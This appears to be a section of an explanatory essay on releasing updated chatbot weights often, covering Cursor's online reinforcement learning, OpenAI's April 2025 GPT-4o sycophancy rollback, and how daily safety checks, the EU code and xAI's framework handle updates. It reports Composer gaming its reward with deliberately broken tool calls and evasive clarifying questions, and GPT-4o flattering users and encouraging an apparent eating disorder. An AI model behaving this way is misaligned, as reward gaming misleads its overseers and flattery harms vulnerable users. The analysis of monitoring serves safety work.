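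## Cursor and GPT-4o: releasing changed weights often

Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, has shown that a company can update the weights of a live product several times a day. But its updates teach a model how to behave in one narrow task, and the company can quickly tell from users' reactions whether an update worked. A general chatbot is harder to check, and a company that updated one daily would have to decide every day whether to release the new weights. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that had passed its tests, then withdrew it within days because the model flattered users and validated their bad ideas.

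### Learning when to suggest nothing

Cursor's Tab model predicts a programmer's next edit and suggests it, and the programmer can press Tab to accept. The model handles over 400 million requests a day. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jain, 2025) describes how Cursor uses programmers' reactions to these suggestions for reinforcement learning.

In a simplified version of the method, an accepted suggestion earns a reward of 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If a programmer would accept a suggestion with probability $p$, the expected reward for showing it is

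$$0.75p - 0.25(1-p) = p - 0.25$$

Showing a suggestion with a 40% chance of acceptance has an expected reward of 0.15, and showing one with a 10% chance has an expected reward of −0.15. The model therefore gets the most reward by showing only suggestions with at least a 25% chance.

Training follows a formula called the policy gradient:

$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi(a \mid s, \theta)\cdot R(s,a)\big]$$

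Here $J$ is the average reward, $\theta$ the weights, $s$ the state of the code, $a$ the model's action and $R$ the reward. Each step makes rewarded actions more probable and penalised ones less probable. The formula holds only if the actions come from the model in training, so Cursor has to release a new version after each update to collect fresh reactions. In September 2025, each cycle took 1.5 to 2 hours. Training on news doesn't require frequent releases, because the articles don't depend on which model is being trained.

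The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If both figures are relative changes over the same number of requests, the number of accepted suggestions hardly changed (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01), and nearly all of the improvement came from leaving out suggestions that users would have rejected.

### A new Composer every five hours

Cursor later applied a similar method to Composer, a model that carries out longer programming tasks. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (2026), describe a cycle of about five hours:

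1. Software collects billions of tokens from users' interactions with the current version and turns their responses into rewards.
2. Training adjusts all the model's weights.
3. Cursor runs the new version through its test suites to look for significant regressions.
4. If the results are good, Cursor releases the new version.

In A/B tests, which give different versions to different users, the training improved Composer 1.5 slightly. Its edits stayed in people's code 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups, and delays fell by 10.3%. Cursor gives no margins of error, but with this much traffic, even small differences could be real. Jackson and colleagues name one test suite, CursorBench, and don't mention testing refusals.

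Composer also found ways to get rewards without doing better work. Cursor originally discarded examples in which the model made an invalid tool call, such as a malformed request to read a file. On tasks it was likely to fail, Composer learned to make a broken call on purpose, because that avoided a negative reward. Cursor fixed this by counting broken calls as failures. Composer also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, since it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. This would have sharply reduced how often it made edits, but Cursor noticed the trend through monitoring and changed the reward.

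Jackson and colleagues argue that such tricks are harder to get away with in a live product, because real users want their work done. This is plausible for code, which a programmer can run, but much less so for news. A user who asks who won an election may accept the wrong name, and a reward based on that reaction would reinforce the mistake.

Cursor's five-hour cycle teaches behaviour, and the company adds knowledge separately. Rush writes in *A technical report on Composer 2* that the company first continued pretraining an open model, Kimi K2.5, on a data mix that emphasised code, and then used reinforcement learning. The cycle is therefore good evidence that a company can train, test and release weights quickly, but weak evidence that a model can absorb each day's news. If Musk's claim that Grok learns weekly is accurate, he may be describing something closer to Cursor's method.

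### What changed in GPT-4o

OpenAI's update was also mainly about behaviour. In its first year, GPT-4o received five major updates to its personality and helpfulness, each with new post-training. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the April update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory and "fresher data". One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers.

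Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. The company's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy, or excessive agreement and flattery, in check. A simple example shows how this can happen. Suppose training scores two answers to a user's poor business plan:

| Answer | Main reward | User rating |
|---|---|---|
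| Candid | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Flattering | 0.6 | 0.9 |

If user ratings have weight $w$ and the main reward has weight $1-w$, the candid answer leads by $0.2(1-w) - 0.4w = 0.2 - 0.6w$. With $w$ = 0.2, its lead is 0.08. A change that raises $w$ to 0.25 still leaves it ahead by 0.05, so that change looks harmless. Three such changes raise $w$ to 0.35, and the flattering answer wins by 0.01. (These numbers are invented, and OpenAI hasn't published the real weights.)

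The fresher data may have contributed, but OpenAI does not report its effect separately, and user feedback seems a more likely cause. The episode is therefore better evidence about release decisions than about training on recent information.

### Good test results and uneasy testers

Before releasing the update, OpenAI ran automated evaluations on subjects such as maths, coding and personality, and the results generally looked good. Its safety evaluations focused on harm caused by malicious users. In an A/B test, the small number of users who tried the model seemed to like it.

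OpenAI also had experienced staff talk to the model. Some felt its behaviour was slightly off, and some were concerned about its changed tone and style, but the testers didn't explicitly flag sycophancy. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk for some time. The company had to weigh the testers' unease against the good scores, and it released the update.

The A/B test relied partly on thumbs-up ratings, which the update had also trained the model to earn, so a model that had learned to please people would do well on it. A release test needs to measure something other than what the training rewarded.

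After the release, users found that ChatGPT praised almost any idea, and VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) reports that it even supported outright delusions. DeepLearning.AI's *The User Is Always… a Genius!* cites a Bloomberg report that ChatGPT wrote affirmations celebrating hunger for a user who pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for them. This failure differs from answering a malicious request, so a test of ordinary refusals could easily have missed it.

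### Four days in April

| Date in 2025 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Thursday, April 24 | OpenAI began releasing the update |
| Friday, April 25 | It completed the release |
| Sunday, April 27 | After two days of monitoring, the fault was clear. Late that night, OpenAI changed the system prompt to reduce the flattery |
| Monday, April 28 | It began returning users to the previous version |
| Tuesday, April 29 | Free users had the old version, and paying users were due to get it later that day |

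The last row comes from The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025), which relayed a post by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive.

The new system prompt was a quick, partial repair, because it changed the context but left the faulty weights in use. Replacing the weights took about 24 hours because OpenAI wanted to keep the service stable and avoid causing new problems. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, so even a brief fault could reach a very large audience.

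OpenAI had expected the update to be subtle and hadn't announced it in advance. It concluded that there is "no such thing as a 'small' launch" and promised to let behaviour problems block a release even when the scores look good. It also planned an optional early testing phase for interested users. These are sensible changes, but it is hard to have experienced testers judge a new version every day. If 1% of daily updates had a serious fault that automated tests missed, a company would release three or four faulty versions a year.

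### How many prompts a daily check needs

Suppose a chatbot complies with 1% of harmful requests, and an update raises this to 2%. To find out, the developer could give each version a separate random sample of harmful requests and compare the results. The number of requests needed for each version is approximately

$$n = \frac{(z_\alpha + z_\beta)^2\,\big[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_2-p_1)^2}$$

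Here $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two rates. Setting $z_\alpha$ to 1.96 gives a 5% chance of an alarm when nothing has changed. Setting $z_\beta$ to 0.84 gives 80% power, which is the chance of an alarm when the rate really has risen from 1% to 2%. The result is

$$n = \frac{2.8^2 \times 0.0295}{0.0001} \approx 2{,}300$$

If the rate of harmful answers rose from 1% to 2%, a developer testing 2,300 prompts per version would expect 23 harmful answers from the old version and 46 from the new one. The 330 prompts that Qi and colleagues used were enough to reveal large jumps, but with that many the developer would detect a rise from 1% to 2% less than one time in five.

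A daily schedule also produces false alarms. If no update ever changed the refusal rate, this test would raise an alarm on 5% of 365 releases, or about 18 times a year. About half would be apparent improvements, which wouldn't delay anything, but each of the others would need an investigation or a second test. With a release every five hours, there would be about 88 false alarms a year.

Lowering the false alarm rate from 5% to 0.1% only raises the requirement from 2,300 prompts to about 5,000. The developer would then expect one false alarm every two or three years.

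Other complications raise the number further:

- A developer may want to test each kind of harm separately. With 11 independent categories and a 5% false-alarm rate for each, the chance of at least one false alarm per release is 43%. Each category also needs its own 2,300 prompts to detect the same change, which makes about 25,000 for each version.
- Software that grades the answers makes mistakes. If it catches every harmful answer but also marks 1% of safe ones as harmful, the measured rates are about 2% and 3%. Telling those apart takes about 3,900 prompts.

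Even 25,000 short answers would be a small job for a company that runs a popular chatbot. Keeping the prompts representative would be harder. If engineers adjust the training every day until the model passes the same test, the model may do well on those prompts while getting worse on the requests people send.

### Why yesterday's version is a poor reference

The simplest daily check compares today's version with yesterday's. This can catch a sudden failure, but it will almost certainly miss a slow one.

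Suppose each daily update raises the rate of harmful answers by 0.02 percentage points, starting from 1%. After 50 days the rate has doubled, and after a year it is 8.3%. The table gives the chance that a test with 2,300 prompts per version raises an alarm on a particular day.

| Days of updates | True rate of harmful answers | Compared with the previous day | Compared with the original version |
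|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.02% | 5% | 5% |
| 25 | 1.5% | 5% | 33% |
| 50 | 2% | 5% | 80% |
| 100 | 3% | 5% | Over 99% |

The daily comparison still flags a change only 5% of the time, which is its false-alarm rate. Reliably detecting the first day's change would take about 3.9 million prompts for each version. Comparing each update with a fixed reference version works much better, because the small changes add up. Cursor's problem with clarifying questions built up in this way. A chart of Composer's editing rate over time shows a decline that might not be visible between two consecutive versions.

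The developer can measure the fixed version once, with a very large sample, and reuse the result. If that measurement is precise enough to treat as exact, each new version needs only about 1,000 prompts to detect a rise from 1% to 2%. A small reference sample would be a mistake because any error in it would affect every later comparison. For example, the original version might score 1.5% when its true rate is 1%.

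A fixed reference is suitable for checking behaviour that should stay the same, such as refusals and candour. It doesn't suit answers about the news, where agreement with an old version may mean that the update failed. The developer should test those with fresh questions whose answers are known. The developer should replace the reference only after a new full evaluation, because moving it forward every month would hide any drift that had already happened.

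### When the EU code requires a new evaluation

The European Union's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) doesn't require a full evaluation after every change to a model's weights. Its safety chapter is a voluntary way for developers of the most advanced models to comply with the EU's AI Act. Developers who sign it commit to two levels of testing.

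The lighter level consists of tests, which can be automated, at trigger points the developer chooses. These points could be defined by elapsed time, the amount of training compute or a stage of development, so a daily update could be a trigger point. In the fuller process, the developer identifies and analyses serious risks, decides whether they are acceptable, and adds protections if they aren't. This happens before a model first goes on the market, and again when the developer has reason to believe its earlier justification for accepting the risks no longer holds, for example because further post-training has materially changed the model's capabilities or tendencies.

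If a deliberate change triggers this process, the developer must finish it and update its report before releasing the change. It doesn't have to repeat parts of an earlier assessment that are still appropriate. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, also reads the code as requiring the process before a significant update. Developers must also give the EU's AI Office an updated report on their most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions, such as when a more capable model will replace the current one within a month.

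So most daily news updates probably wouldn't need the full process, provided the developer could justify calling them immaterial. The code sets no number for this. Its main concerns are also narrower than everything that can go wrong with a chatbot. It names four risks that every signatory must assess:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks
- loss of human control over a model
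- large-scale cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of large populations or important decision-makers

It tells developers to consider other risks, including public mental health. But an update that caused a chatbot to flatter people might not trigger a full assessment.

The code sensibly reduces some duties, such as outside testing, for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a safe reference model. To qualify, the new version must score no higher on relevant capability tests, apart from minor increases that don't materially raise the risk, and must have no other known difference likely to make it materially more dangerous. The reference model must either have completed the full process, with its report delivered to the AI Office, or have been on the market before the code came out. Yesterday's version therefore wouldn't qualify as a reference merely because it resembled the version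 before it.

### Grok's own framework

xAI's rules leave more room for judgement. xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026), effective June 30, appears to be the company's latest version. It promises a full assessment of frontier models at least once a year. The company "may" also run smaller evaluations at trigger points, which may include the release of an updated model.

Another passage requires evaluations before models are released to the public. If every changed set of weights counts as a model, Grok would need an evaluation before each daily release. If it counts as an update to a model already in service, the word "may" seems to leave the decision to the company. The framework doesn't settle which reading applies.

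The December version of the framework, xAI (2025), covered malicious use and loss of control. The June version adds harmful manipulation, which is relevant to a chatbot that tells people about elections. In it, xAI also promises to measure deception and sycophancy, though it treats them mainly as signs of a possible loss of control. The company's possible responses to an incident include temporarily shutting down a system.

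Other developers' frameworks also focus on dangerous capabilities. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares policies from developers including Meta, Amazon and Microsoft, and lists shared elements such as capability thresholds and conditions for halting a release. Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) distinguishes monitoring for early signs of high-risk capabilities from a deeper assessment. Training on one night's news is unlikely to push a model over such a threshold. The model is more likely to refuse less reliably or agree with users too much, so passing a capability test wouldn't be enough.

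### Which tests fit into a day

| Test | Every day? | Main constraint |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | Yes | The developer needs a large and changing set of prompts |
| Following instructions and using search tools | Yes | Software can check most results |
| Older facts | Yes | The answers must still be correct |
| Last night's news | Yes | Someone has to check new questions and answers |
| Flattery and agreement with false claims | Mostly | Another model usually has to judge the answers |
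| Conversations with experienced staff | Briefly | A few people can try only a small number of subjects |
| A/B tests | Only short ones | Some harms take days to appear |
| Expert red-teaming | No | Specialists need time to invent and try new attacks |
| Studies of whether people can misuse the model | No | Researchers have to recruit participants and observe them |

Red-teaming means trying to make a model misbehave. Software can replay known attacks every day, but finding new ones takes skilled people. Under the EU code, at least 20 business days is considered appropriate for designing, running and analysing most evaluations of serious risks. In those four weeks or so, a company that updated its model daily would release about 28 more versions. The experts' findings would still be useful, but they would apply to a model the company had already replaced. Mathematical limits on each update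 could reduce this problem, but nobody has made them work for a whole chatbot.

A developer can limit the damage from a missed fault by releasing each version in stages. Samwald and colleagues give gradually expanding access as an example of a safety measure. If 1% of users get the update first and have a million conversations, a fault that affects one conversation in 10,000 should appear about 100 times. But the developer still has to recognise the fault, and users' reactions may not reveal it, since the users in OpenAI's small test mostly liked the faulty model. Staging also delays the news, because three days of testing on a small group would mean that most users always had weights at least three days out of date.

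A company can afford to keep old versions so that it can return to them. At two bytes per weight, a model with 1.5 trillion weights takes up 3 terabytes, so a year of daily versions would need about 1,100 terabytes. The harder problem is that each daily version normally builds on the last. If OpenAI had trained and released a new version every day in April 2025, three or four more would have followed the faulty one before the rollback ended. They might all have inherited the flattery, and OpenAI would then have had to go back to the version before the fault and repeat the training since then, as it would to remove a deleted post.
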